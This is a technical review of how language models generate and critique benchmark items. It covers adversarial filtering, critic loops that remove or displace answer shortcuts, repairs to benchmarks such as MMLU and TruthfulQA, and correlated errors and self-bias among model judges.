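Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that a test set made up of questions one model gets wrong is a poor measure of ability. A new model can do well on it by making fewer mistakes than the model used for filtering, or just by making different ones. Suppose that models A and B each get 10% of ordinary items wrong, and that their errors are independent. On a set of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 90%, although neither is better. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50%. A developer could exploit this by training a model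 on different data from the filtering model's, so that it makes different mistakes.

Bowman and Dahl also point out that such a set loses items that test skills the adversary has already mastered, so a later model that lacks one of these skills would not be penalised. They accept that filtering can remove items with trivial giveaways, but they prefer better-designed ordinary test sets with more reliable labels. They also suggest an adversarial competition that would compare systems by how hard it is for people to find valid items that defeat them.

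Kiela and colleagues defend this approach by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical use, and that collecting failures is a reasonable way to look for worst cases. To avoid tailoring the items to one model, they planned a fourth round against two models with different architectures. They also keep collecting new items against newer models. *Adversarial NLI* adds the practical argument that training on its data improved results on existing benchmarks.

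That last argument supports using the data for training, which Bowman and Dahl did not dispute. Using two adversaries answers part of their objection, because each item must then exploit a weakness that both models share. The dataset still omits skills that both have mastered. The worst-case argument is sound if the score is read as a stress test, but it gives little reason to treat a higher score as evidence of better general ability.

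### Do adversarial sets rank models fairly?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets with AFLite, using 18 models as adversaries. AFLite deletes easy items instead of replacing their answer options. It trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representations of the items, using random parts of the data, and drops the items that most of the classifiers label correctly.

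Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made a dataset harder for every model. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three labels, most models had scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none exceeded 45%. The models' ranking also depended on which adversary was used. Some of this variation was probably noise, because most scores now lay between 35% and 45% and a few items could change a model's rank. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher, but their exact order varied.

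Two of the other findings are harder to explain as noise. Models built from the same pretrained model as the adversary did disproportionately badly, as expected from Bowman and Dahl's argument. The filter also kept an unusually large share of items on which human annotators disagreed, the kind that AdvScore penalises. In smaller tests on Adversarial NLI and a similar reading dataset, Phang and colleagues again found that all models scored lower, with signs that the adversary's score fell further.

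BERT-Large came first on HellaSwag even though it did the filtering, but it was also the strongest model in the comparison and could have lost several points to the filter without losing its lead. Phang and colleagues conclude only that developers should allow for these biases when they compare models, not that they should abandon adversarial sets.

### From a classifier's score to written objections

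SWAG's history suggests that a critic loop also depends on its generator. However many times a critic flags a distractor, revision helps only if the generator can write one without the feature that gives it away. Generators write far better now than in 2018, but the leaks in the YourBench replica of MMLU suggest that fluent writing alone does not solve the problem.

The fairness findings apply most directly to loops that include a solver, such as the anomaly protocol, in which an item enters the benchmark when a student fails it. A critic that only reads items does not select them for having answered them wrongly, so there is less reason to expect the same penalty for its model family.

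Written objections are clearly better than filters for repairing individual items. SWAG's discriminator could reject an ending but not identify what was wrong with it, and AFLite cannot distinguish an item with a shortcut from one that is merely easy. A critic can point out that only one option gives a date, and the generator can then fix that option without discarding the question. A critic can also object that a distractor is correct. HellaSwag's filter could not do this, so crowd workers had to.

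The critic is worse than a discriminator at detecting patterns that appear only across many items. A discriminator learns from thousands of items at once, so it can detect that the longest option is right in 60% of them. The critics described earlier read one item, or a small set from one source, at a time.

Adversarial filtering also let its developers measure whether shortcuts remained, which a critic's verdicts do not. When BERT-Large's accuracy stayed at 75% on SWAG's endings, Zellers and colleagues could see that the filter had failed. An acceptance rate like the 97% in *LiveClin* would look the same whether the shortcuts were gone or the critic had missed them.

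## When one cue is removed, does another take its place?

Answering this directly would require a fresh partial-input test on the same items before and after a critic loop, and none of the developers discussed so far report one. The closest substitute is the record of how Chen and colleagues tuned CLAIM, their generator of English exercises. Repairs to published benchmarks are less direct evidence, but they show how rewriting affects test items in general. The theory is less direct still, because it comes from image classification.

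### Four rounds of rules in CLAIM

When CLAIM's evaluator rejected gap-fill items, Chen and colleagues looked for the faults, added new rules to the prompts and generated another batch, so no single item went through all the rounds. The table covers Gemini 3.1 Pro on exercises for grade 12, the last year of American high school.

| Round | Rules, roughly | Main additions | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
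| 0 | 15 | Core rules | 89% |
| 1 | 25 | Substitution tests for keyed answers, factual rigour | 92.7% |
| 2 | 35 | No answers that a student can copy from the text, finer distinctions between academic terms | 91% |
| 3 | 42 | No fixed phrases before the gap, a second reading for consistency, an audit of the explanation | 93.2% |

These pass rates are too close together to support strong conclusions about any one round. When the evaluator scored the same batch twice, the rate changed by 1.8 points on average. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues give a different rise for the same model and grade, from 82.9% to 90.2%.

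The ban on fixed phrases is the best evidence that a rule can remove a cue. Chen and colleagues report that this ban reduced a class of errors more than any other added rule, but they give no count. Round 3 also introduced two other groups of rules, so the ban's effect is harder to isolate.

These errors are also the evaluator's complaints, mainly that an item was easier than its label. The ban probably eliminated many gaps like "badge of ____". But no solver tried the new sentences with the rest of the passage hidden, so a different cue could have given the answer away, as "with a" did in the simile item.

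The evidence for displacement concerns answer keys. After round 2, new rules made the generator stricter, for example by telling it to accept only the standard academic term. Chen and colleagues read every failing grade 12 item by hand and found that wrongly accepted words, such as "skeptical" for a passage that demonstrates irony, fell from 8 cases to 3, while cases where the key left out a word that fit rose from 2 to 4.

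A simple model explains why one error might replace the other. Suppose the generator estimates how well each candidate word fits and puts those above some threshold into the key. A stricter rule raises the threshold, which keeps out more wrong words but also more right ones. To reduce both errors, the generator has to get better at telling right words from wrong ones. This fits another result from Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 passed 96.7% of the time under the same rules that got Gemini to 90.2%.

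The counts are weak evidence because each round had only 10 to 12 failing items, from one grade and one generator. If the relative likelihood of the two kinds of error had not changed, a shift at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in seven. Chen and colleagues describe the total as roughly constant, but it was 10 in one round (8 + 2) and 7 in the other (3 + 4).

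Omissions may have barely risen as a share of items. If 10 to 12 items failed, a pass rate of 91% implies a batch of about 110 to 130 items, and a pass rate of 93.2% implies about 150 to 180. If the counts and pass rates describe the same batches, omissions went from roughly 2% of items to slightly more than 2%.

An omission also isn't a shortcut, because it causes a correct answer to be marked wrong and doesn't help anyone guess. The audit therefore suggests how one flaw can turn into another when a single decision controls both, but it contains no example of one shortcut replacing another.

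### Repairs to published benchmarks

Balepur and colleagues used *BenchMarker* to compare two benchmarks with their repaired versions. One repaired version, MMLU-Redux, corrects ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys in MMLU. The table shows the share of items with a shortcut under *BenchMarker*'s rule, the average share of its 19 writing rules that an item breaks, and the average score of ten models given the complete items.

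| Benchmark | Items with a shortcut | Writing rules broken | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 31% | 42% | 78% |
| GoldenSwag | 34% | 44% | 84% |
| MMLU | 12% | 12% | 79% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12% | 15% | 63% |
| MMLU-Redux | 13% | 12% | 81% |

Each repair did what its makers wanted. Scores rose where they corrected or removed faulty items, and fell on MMLU-Pro, where they wanted harder questions. No repair lowered the share of items with a shortcut, though none had this as its main aim.

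Some other flaws became more common. In GoldenSwag, items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and items with uneven option lengths fell from 52% to 43%. But items with grammatical mismatches between the question and the options rose from 68% to 79%. In MMLU-Pro, items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and items with a distractor that was also correct rose from 10% to 22%.

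GoldenSwag's makers only deleted items, so no item gained a grammatical error. The share of items with such errors rose because these items passed the filters more often than others, perhaps because nearly all the remaining items came from WikiHow. Balepur and colleagues conclude that fixing one flaw can add others, but this wording is misleading for GoldenSwag.

MMLU-Pro did gain new text, since a model wrote extra distractors for it. But an item with nine distractors has more chances to contain a bad one than an item with three. Suppose every distractor is implausible with the same probability, independently of the others. If 7% of items with three distractors contain an implausible one, the share among items with nine should be

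1 − (1 − 0.07)³ ≈ 20%.

For distractors that are also correct, the same calculation raises the figure from 10% to 27%. Both results are slightly higher than what *BenchMarker* found, so the model's distractors may individually have been no worse than the old ones. The items were still worse, because one extra correct option is enough to spoil a question. A loop that adds text to an item can introduce flaws in the same way, even if the writer is careful.

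MMLU-Redux is the counterexample. It corrected the answer keys, and the other measures barely changed, probably because correcting a key leaves the options as they were.

Balepur and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles one turn of a critic loop. They asked three models to correct TruthfulQA items, showing them the writing errors that *BenchMarker* had detected, and then checked the new versions against the same rules.

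| Model rewriting the items | Two or more errors, before | Two or more errors, after | No errors, after | At least one new error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 64% | 26% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet | 97% | 64% | 32% | 68% |
| Qwen 235B | 97% | 68% | 26% | 62% |

More than half of the rewritten items had an error that the original did not have, but the items improved overall. At most 3% were error-free before the rewrite, compared with 26% to 32% afterwards.

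The rate of new errors probably includes some false alarms. In *BenchMarker*'s validation, the best single judge agreed with human labels on 82% of the checks for writing errors. Suppose that an original item had passed 15 of the 19 checks, and that the judge wrongly objects to 5% of clean checks on the rewritten text. It would then report at least one new error in

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

of items, even if the rewriting had done no damage. Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent or equally common for every rule, but a control with harmless paraphrases would have helped to separate them from new errors.

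The experiment also stopped after one rewrite, whereas a critic loop would send items with new errors back for another. If each rewrite had an independent 30% chance of producing an item without detectable errors, 97% of items would reach that point within ten rounds. Some items would be harder to fix, so the real figure would be lower. Repeated rewriting can therefore remove new flaws if the critic checks for them.

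### TruthfulQA with only two options

The revision of TruthfulQA removed one cue completely. After TurnTrout showed that the odd one out often gave the answer away, the benchmark's makers released a version with only two answers per question, one correct and one incorrect, so neither could be the odd one out.

Chandak and colleagues then trained their options-only model on the new version, and it picked the correct answer 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the chance-corrected score is 0.66. Removing the most obvious cue therefore left plenty for a solver to use. TurnTrout's decision tree could reach 79.6% on the old version, which would be a corrected score of about 0.75 if those items had five or six options, as *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* describes. The lower score on the new version does not mean that the leak shrank, because the decision tree and the trained model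 are different tests.

*Judging by the Cover* identifies part of what was left. A classifier that used only six surface features, such as the number of negations and the length of each answer, was right 68.9% of the time on the revised version. *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If the two answers in a pair were independent in this respect, a solver could choose the answer that opens with a negation, guess when neither or both do, and be right in

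0.25 × 0.94 + ½(1 − 0.25 × 0.94 − 0.75 × 0.06) ≈ 60%

of cases. This rule doesn't even require reading the rest of the answer.

One cue can also stand in for another in the classifier. Removing the feature that records an opening negation did not change its accuracy, because the count of negations contains nearly the same information. Removing the count instead lowered accuracy to 62.5%. A critic that banned answers beginning with "No" might therefore achieve little if the generator moved the negation later in the sentence.

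Such a ban would be a bad rule anyway, because TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions and true answers often naturally begin with "No". The 83% will also partly reflect knowledge, since many of the answers are complete claims that a solver can judge without the question. The six-feature classifier doesn't use such knowledge, so its 68.9% is better evidence of a surface cue.

The negations were probably in the benchmark all along. The revision paired existing answers, so it was unlikely to create a new style of writing. TruthfulQA is therefore an example of the mildest form of displacement, in which the other cues simply remain. It doesn't show that removing one cue strengthens the rest.

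### What image classifiers can teach us

Image classifiers can learn shortcuts too. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water, a model may learn to recognise the water instead of the birds. In 2023, Li, Evtimov and others described a "Whac-a-Mole" effect, in which training a model to ignore one shortcut could increase its reliance on another.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out when this should happen in a simple mathematical model. Each input has a core feature, such as the shape of the bird, and several shortcuts, such as the background and a watermark. Each feature points to the correct label with some probability ρ above one half. Its influence on the classifier is

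s = ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

Developers "cover" a shortcut by editing the training images so that it no longer predicts the label, for example by swapping the backgrounds at random. The trained classifier then ignores that shortcut. On images where the core feature is intact, it gives the right label when

M = s(core) + Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label) − Σ s(uncovered shortcuts that point to the wrong label)

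is above zero.

Suppose the core has an influence of 2, the background 3 and the watermark 2.5, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.88, 0.95 and 0.92. On images where the background is helpful and the watermark is misleading, M = 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 with the background visible, and the classifier is right. Covering the background reduces M to 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. The watermark's influence hasn't changed, but the background no longer outweighs it.

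Images on which both shortcuts mislead are the worst case. Covering the background improves their M from −3.5 to −0.5, though the label is still wrong. Alavi's main result is that accuracy on the worst group of images never falls as developers cover more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups can. A group goes from right to wrong if the newly covered shortcut had been helping it and M was above zero but no larger than that shortcut's influence.

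The proof makes strong assumptions: the classifier is linear, the features are independent once the label is known, and the edits randomise every covered shortcut in every training image. The version above also assumes unlimited data. For data without noise, Alavi proves a similar rule in which a feature's size determines its influence.

Experiments with deep networks mostly agreed with the theory. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% when neither was covered to 98.2% when both were.

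Alavi also analysed mistakes by the validator, the model that checks whether an edit has preserved the correct label. Sometimes a validator accepts an image in which the bird itself has changed but the old label remains. If p is the probability that the core feature is right, and R is the summed influence of the uncovered shortcuts, the theory tolerates such mistakes up to a share of

δ* = (p − 1/(1 + e^(−R)))/(2p − 1)

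of the accepted edits. With p = 0.9 and one uncovered shortcut that is right 80% of the time, δ* is 0.125. With every shortcut covered, it is 0.5. In the bird experiment with only the background covered, a 5% rate of such mistakes cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Alavi's first prediction had put the tolerance at 10% in this case, and he had to lower it to 3% to allow for the small number of waterbirds in the data.

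All this concerns classifiers trained on edited data. A critic loop edits test items and doesn't train the solvers that later answer them. Still, a solver may weigh several cues at once, as Alavi's classifier does. If a critic removes a cue that usually points to the right option, the solver may then follow a misleading cue that the removed one had outweighed. Its score on those items would fall, even though the misleading cue had not become any stronger.

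A mistake like the validator's can also occur in a critic loop, when a revision changes which answer is correct but the key stays the same. Careful solvers are then marked wrong, while any that follow a cue towards the old key are marked right.

### When a loop should be expected to displace a cue

Whether a revision can create a new cue depends on what the reviser knows. Suppose someone rewrites the two options of an item without seeing the question or knowing which option is correct. Let K(z | u, v) be the chance that options u and v become the new pair z. As before, P and Q are the probabilities of a pair when the correct option comes first or second, and P′ and Q′ are the same probabilities after the rewriting. For each new pair,

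|P′(z) − Q′(z)| ≤ Σ K(z | u, v) |P(u, v) − Q(u, v)|.

For any given u and v, the chances K add up to 1, so summing over all new pairs gives

TV(P′, Q′) ≤ TV(P, Q).

A blind rewrite therefore can't make the options reveal more about the answer than they did before. In a critic loop, the generator has the answer key, so K can differ between right and wrong options and the guarantee no longer holds. The generator usually needs the key, because otherwise it might turn a distractor into a second correct answer.

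The shipyard item from earlier shows how knowledge of the key can do harm. The critic objects that copper is the only metal among three kinds of wood, and the generator replaces the woods:

> Which material did the shipyard fix to the hull below the waterline? (A) iron (B) lead (C) zinc (D) copper

The critic then compares the item with its source and objects that "copper" is imprecise. The generator changes one option:

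> Which material did the shipyard fix to the hull below the waterline? (A) iron (B) lead (C) zinc (D) thin copper plates nailed over felt

The correct option is now the longest and most detailed. If the critic's criteria cover odd categories and factual precision but not length, the critic will accept this version. Both of the critic's objections were reasonable, and the generator's revisions addressed both. The new cue was likely because the criteria were incomplete, the generator was free to add text, and acceptance depended only on the criteria.

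A longer list would catch this case, but it has to cover cues that overlap. *Judging by the Cover* also examined MedHallu, a benchmark in which a model wrote false answers alongside genuine medical conclusions. Length alone distinguished the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.710, while all six surface features together reached 0.821. A critic that checked only for equal lengths would probably have left much of the remaining difference.

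Long revision sequences also raise the risk. Suppose each revision removes a listed cue with probability r and independently adds an unlisted one with probability q. The unlisted cue stays, since nobody is looking for it, and the loop continues until the listed cue is gone. The share of these items that end up with a new cue is

q/(r + q − rq).

With r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the share is about 18%. The loop has removed the original cue from every item and put a new one into fewer than one in five, a clear net gain. With q = 0.5, the share is 67%, and most of the benefit is gone. If the new cue is also easier for models to use than the old one, the benchmark could be worse than before. No published experiment on a critic loop measures r or q for shortcuts, so these values are only illustrative.

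The loop's own verdicts can't show whether a cue was removed or replaced, because every accepted item satisfies the list. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe a similar problem in *Auditing the Audit*, where they tested benchmarks by editing the questions and measuring how models' scores changed. Some edits never reached the scoring program, and when they fixed this, they introduced another error that set the measured effect of some edits to exactly zero. They noticed the new error only because they inspected the probabilities behind the scores. The analogy is loose, because this was a programming error and not a flaw in a test item, but in both cases the result looked normal after the repair.

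### When a cue simply disappears

Removing one cue does not have to introduce another. The first revision of the shipyard item replaced three woods with three metals, and its options have no obvious outlier in category, length or detail. If the critic had accepted that version, the original cue would have been gone, with no apparent replacement. The generator introduced the later cue in response to a separate objection about precision, and could have avoided it by adding similar detail to the distractors.

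Some repairs are unlikely to introduce a new cue. If the correct option is too often in position D, a program can shuffle the options at random. Position then no longer helps predict the answer, and the wording stays the same. Deleting the words that give away a gap-fill answer is almost as safe, as long as the sentence still makes sense without them.

Removing whole items also adds no new text. *Judging by the Cover* gives this as a reason to prune a benchmark instead of rewriting it, since someone would have to check that every rewritten answer is still correctly labeled as true or false. The low AUC on the 476 remaining TruthfulQA pairs would be weak evidence on its own that the cues were removed, because the same six features guided the pruning.

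A second experiment provides better evidence. A model wrote 131 new pairs about common misconceptions in which the surface cues are reversed, so the false answers have the negations, hedges and extra length, while the true ones are bare assertions. *Judging by the Cover* then tested nine classifiers, each built on a different language model and trained to tell true answers from false ones. The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B got only 26.7% of the new pairs right, far below chance, when trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs. It got 24.2% right when trained on 476 pairs chosen at random, and 45.0% when trained on the 476 pruned pairs.

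Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly after training on the pruned pairs. None of the nine changed significantly on another 131 pairs, which the model was told to write naturally, without shaping the answers for or against surface cues. This makes it unlikely that pruning replaced the old cues with equally strong ones that pointed the same way. But the test pairs target the same six features as the pruning, so a cue outside that list could have remained without affecting the result.

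## Do the critic and the generator miss the same flaws?

A critic loop repairs only the flaws that the critic notices. If the critic tends to overlook what the generator overlooks, many of the generator's mistakes will pass, however long the list of criteria. An invented item shows how this can happen:

> Which planet has the hottest surface? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Jupiter
>
> Key: Mercury

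The right answer is Venus, whose thick atmosphere traps heat. A critic that repeats the generator's mistake of assuming the planet nearest the Sun must be the hottest will approve Mercury as the answer. A critic that would answer correctly on its own may still approve Mercury after reading the generator's reasoning ("Mercury is closest to the Sun, so only B fits"), an effect psychologists call anchoring.

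The two models may also prefer the same style. "Badge of ____" is good English, and a critic that would have written the same phrase is unlikely to object to it. Shared style preferences are therefore the most likely of these causes to leave shortcuts in place, while shared beliefs mostly leave wrong answer keys. Anchoring can lead the critic to accept any flaw that the generator has argued for.

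To test this directly, one could plant known shortcuts in items and count how many the generator and its critic both miss. Without that experiment, the evidence has to come from models that answer the same questions, grade the same work or take tests they wrote themselves.

### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will agree on most questions even if they share no weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It compares 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. On average, two models chose the same wrong option in 60% of these cases, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures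 were 42% and 12.7%.

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. According to Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on about 60% of their joint errors. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 74%.

Coming from the same company adds only about 2 points.

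Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one distractor draws 70% of the wrong answers and the other two draw 20% and 10%, two models that err independently will still agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the time when both are wrong. Errors in the answer key also inflate the figure, because two models that both give the right answer are then counted as making the same mistake. Part of the 60% therefore comes from the questions rather than from similarity between the models. Tempting distractors are still a problem for a critic loop, because an option that misled the generator will probably mislead the critic too.

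Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives to each option. Observed agreement is the chance that two answers drawn from the models' probabilities coincide. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are equally good at finding the correct option and spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong ones. The measure is

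κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected).

Suppose two models each assign an average probability of 0.8 to the correct answer on ten-option questions. Their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/9, or about 0.64. If their observed agreement is 0.75, κ is about 0.30.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Wrong answer keys might explain some of it. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they can account for half the errors of a model that scores 90% but only a tenth of the errors of one that scores 50%. Strong models would then look alike partly because they are marked wrong for correct answers to the same items.

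Shared errors also affect grading. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism on HELM, where judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given themselves. A critic that checks an answer key from its own knowledge does the same job as these judges.

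### Judges that apply a rubric

Many critics check an item against a written rubric without answering the question themselves. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether decision models, which return probabilities over the permitted verdicts instead of writing text, make different mistakes at this task than ordinary language models. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, for which human judgments already existed.

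The researchers took the decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets with graded scales. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on Jev's 84 errors, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so. For the Decider, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with an expected 47.9%. The expected figures allow for a judge's tendency to give that wrong answer on that criterion, so general harshness cannot explain the excess.

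An "error" here is a judgment that differs from the human label, and the labels were often disputed. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several human raters, 62 were on cases where the raters disagreed. But on all seven sets the machine judges agreed with one another more than with the people, and on six, Jev and the three language models all gave lower grades than the raters on average. That looks more like a shared standard than a shared factual mistake. It is some of the best available evidence that models share a taste, but it comes from grades of essays and chatbot replies, not test items.

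Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how far such overlap weakens a check. They consider two models that judge the same claims and ask how often both accept a false one. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between these mistakes, the rate of false agreement is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

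Suppose that each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same 4%. If ρ = 0.36, the average the researchers found within model families using one of their two methods, both accept the same 9.8%. The critic would then accept 0.098/0.20 = 49% of the false claims that the generator accepts, although it accepts only 20% of false claims in general.

Choosing the second model from another family lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 in this method. In the example, the critic would still accept 41% of the claims that fooled the generator. The measured effect was even smaller. False agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and in the other method it was slightly higher across families. The researchers tested 15 open models on five datasets and used a simple classifier to read most of the verdicts from the models' internal activations. When they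 used the models' own yes-or-no answers instead, the errors were about equally correlated but more frequent.

Gorbett and colleagues gave their models fixed claims instead of having one model check text the other had written. They expect errors to overlap more when one model checks the other's text, which seems likely because a generator tends to write claims it would rate as plausible.

Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation ρ, the panel is worth about

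n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system that labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so they amounted to about 2.6 votes. Judges from one model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families, and a new prompt for the same model therefore added little. The panel still outperformed each of its members. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 votes, and the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel on all three datasets.

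### Reading the generator's reasoning

The results so far concern models that work separately. CLAIM's reviewer works inside the generator's conversation, so it could also anchor on what the generator wrote, adding to any blind spots the two roles already share.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of errors the review found with the share of its complaints that were justified.

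| What the reviewer could see | F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished piece, in a new session | 28.6% |
| The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| The original instructions and the piece, in a new session | 23.8% |
| The whole conversation and its own first review | 21.7% |

A review in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but not a first review there. The reviewer who saw the whole conversation found a slightly larger share of the errors (28.3%, compared with 27.1% in a new session). Song had reported a clear advantage for the new session in an earlier version, but withdrew that conclusion after excluding one run whose records he could not verify and averaging over the others.

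The experiment is also a weak test of anchoring because Song planted the errors after the model had written the pieces. The conversation contained no argument for these errors and may have contained the correct version. In a critic loop, the generator's reasoning supports the flaw, as in the Mercury example.

Song also cites a study by Tsui that comes closer to this situation. In it, fourteen open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors in text from an outside source. The average "blind spot" was 64.5%. None of these models were reasoning models, so the figure may not hold for the models that developers now use as critics.

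A critic's earlier verdicts can also bias its later ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that judged many comments on a scientific paper in one conversation. After judging that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it applied nearly the same reasoning to all of that reviewer's later comments, though experts rated those comments as correct. A critic that audits several questions about one source together, as in *LiveClin*, could make the same mistake.

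Long exchanges can also distract a critic. In a pilot for *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), reviewers who saw the author's answers to their questions started criticising those answers instead of the work. A new prompt removed the worst cases, but the reviewers still raised too many false alarms.

### When a model takes its own test

If a generator's blind spots end up in its items, the same model should do unusually well when it answers them. Yuan, Li and colleagues tested this with seven models that each wrote a benchmark and then took all seven. They describe the results in *SILENCER* (2025). Because some benchmarks are easier than others, they first divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. Self-bias is then

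(relative score on its own benchmark) − (relative score on a human-written benchmark).

Suppose a model scores 66% on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on a human-written benchmark, where the reference models also average 50%. Its relative scores are 66/60 = 1.10 and 50/50 = 1.00, so its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. The seven models had an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

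Yuan and colleagues changed one part of a benchmark at a time to find the causes. In mathematics, a model's relative score on the benchmark rose by 0.021 when it only paraphrased human-written questions. The score rose by 0.025 when the model chose the questions but o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reworded and answered them. It rose by 0.092 when humans wrote the questions and the model wrote the answer keys. The order was the same in language understanding, where wrong answer keys accounted for about 80% of the effect.

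A model that writes a wrong answer key often makes the same mistake when it answers the question, so the benchmark counts its mistake as correct. As a critic, it would probably approve the key for the same reason. The model's own benchmark may contain fewer wrong keys than this test implies, because the test has it label whatever human-written questions it receives, whereas a generator can stick to questions it knows how to answer.

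Yuan and colleagues then tried several remedies:

- **Pooled topics:** each generator draws on topics that all the generators have proposed.
- **Cross-paraphrasing:** a randomly chosen generator rewords each question.
- **Label calibration:** the original generator reconsiders its key after reading the other generators' answers and reasons.
- **Mixing:** the final benchmark combines items from several generators, either equally or with more weight on the benchmarks whose results best match those of the whole mixture.

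The table shows the results for mathematics. The last column is the correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and on a human-written one.

| Version | Self-bias | Correlation with human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| Pooled topics | 0.118 | 0.789 |
| Cross-paraphrasing | 0.107 | 0.795 |
| Label calibration | 0.111 | 0.830 |
| These three together | 0.100 | 0.837 |
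| The three, with equal mixing | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| The three, with weighted mixing | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating items, the full method lowered self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833, while using about 30% more tokens.

Most of the drop in self-bias came from mixing items from different generators, which largely dilutes the bias. In an equal mixture from three generators, each model writes a third of the items, so its advantage should shrink to about a third even if no item improves. Yuan and colleagues measured a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators, close to a third of 0.100. Mixing makes the comparison between models fairer but leaves the flaws in the items.

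The keys themselves improved only modestly. According to o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%, so the number of wrong keys fell by about an eighth. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the keys became slightly worse. The generators had read other models' answers and reasons before reconsidering, so they had more help than a critic loop with a single model would give them.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation without answer keys. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language pair, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts ranked the translations. The researchers compared the rank each model gave itself with the average rank it received from the other two. On average across translations into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, each model ranked itself first.

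Models gained an advantage both from writing the test and from grading it. When an independent metric did the grading, the models that wrote the test gained between 0.09 and 0.24 places in a ranking of three. When they also graded it, they gained between 0.26 and 0.55 places. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage from writing to repetitive texts. In languages the models handle poorly, each model reused its own stock patterns, so its texts were more like one another than like the other models' texts, even when the topics differed. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba were badly repetitive.

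Under the independent metric, models had a smaller advantage on their own texts when the benchmark kept the 50 most varied of the 200 texts rather than the 50 least varied. The advantage was 0.17 places instead of 0.24 for Gemini and 0.20 instead of 0.30 for GPT-4.1, and it vanished for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the filter no longer significantly reduced GPT-4.1's advantage. Self-bias was small to begin with for texts written in English.

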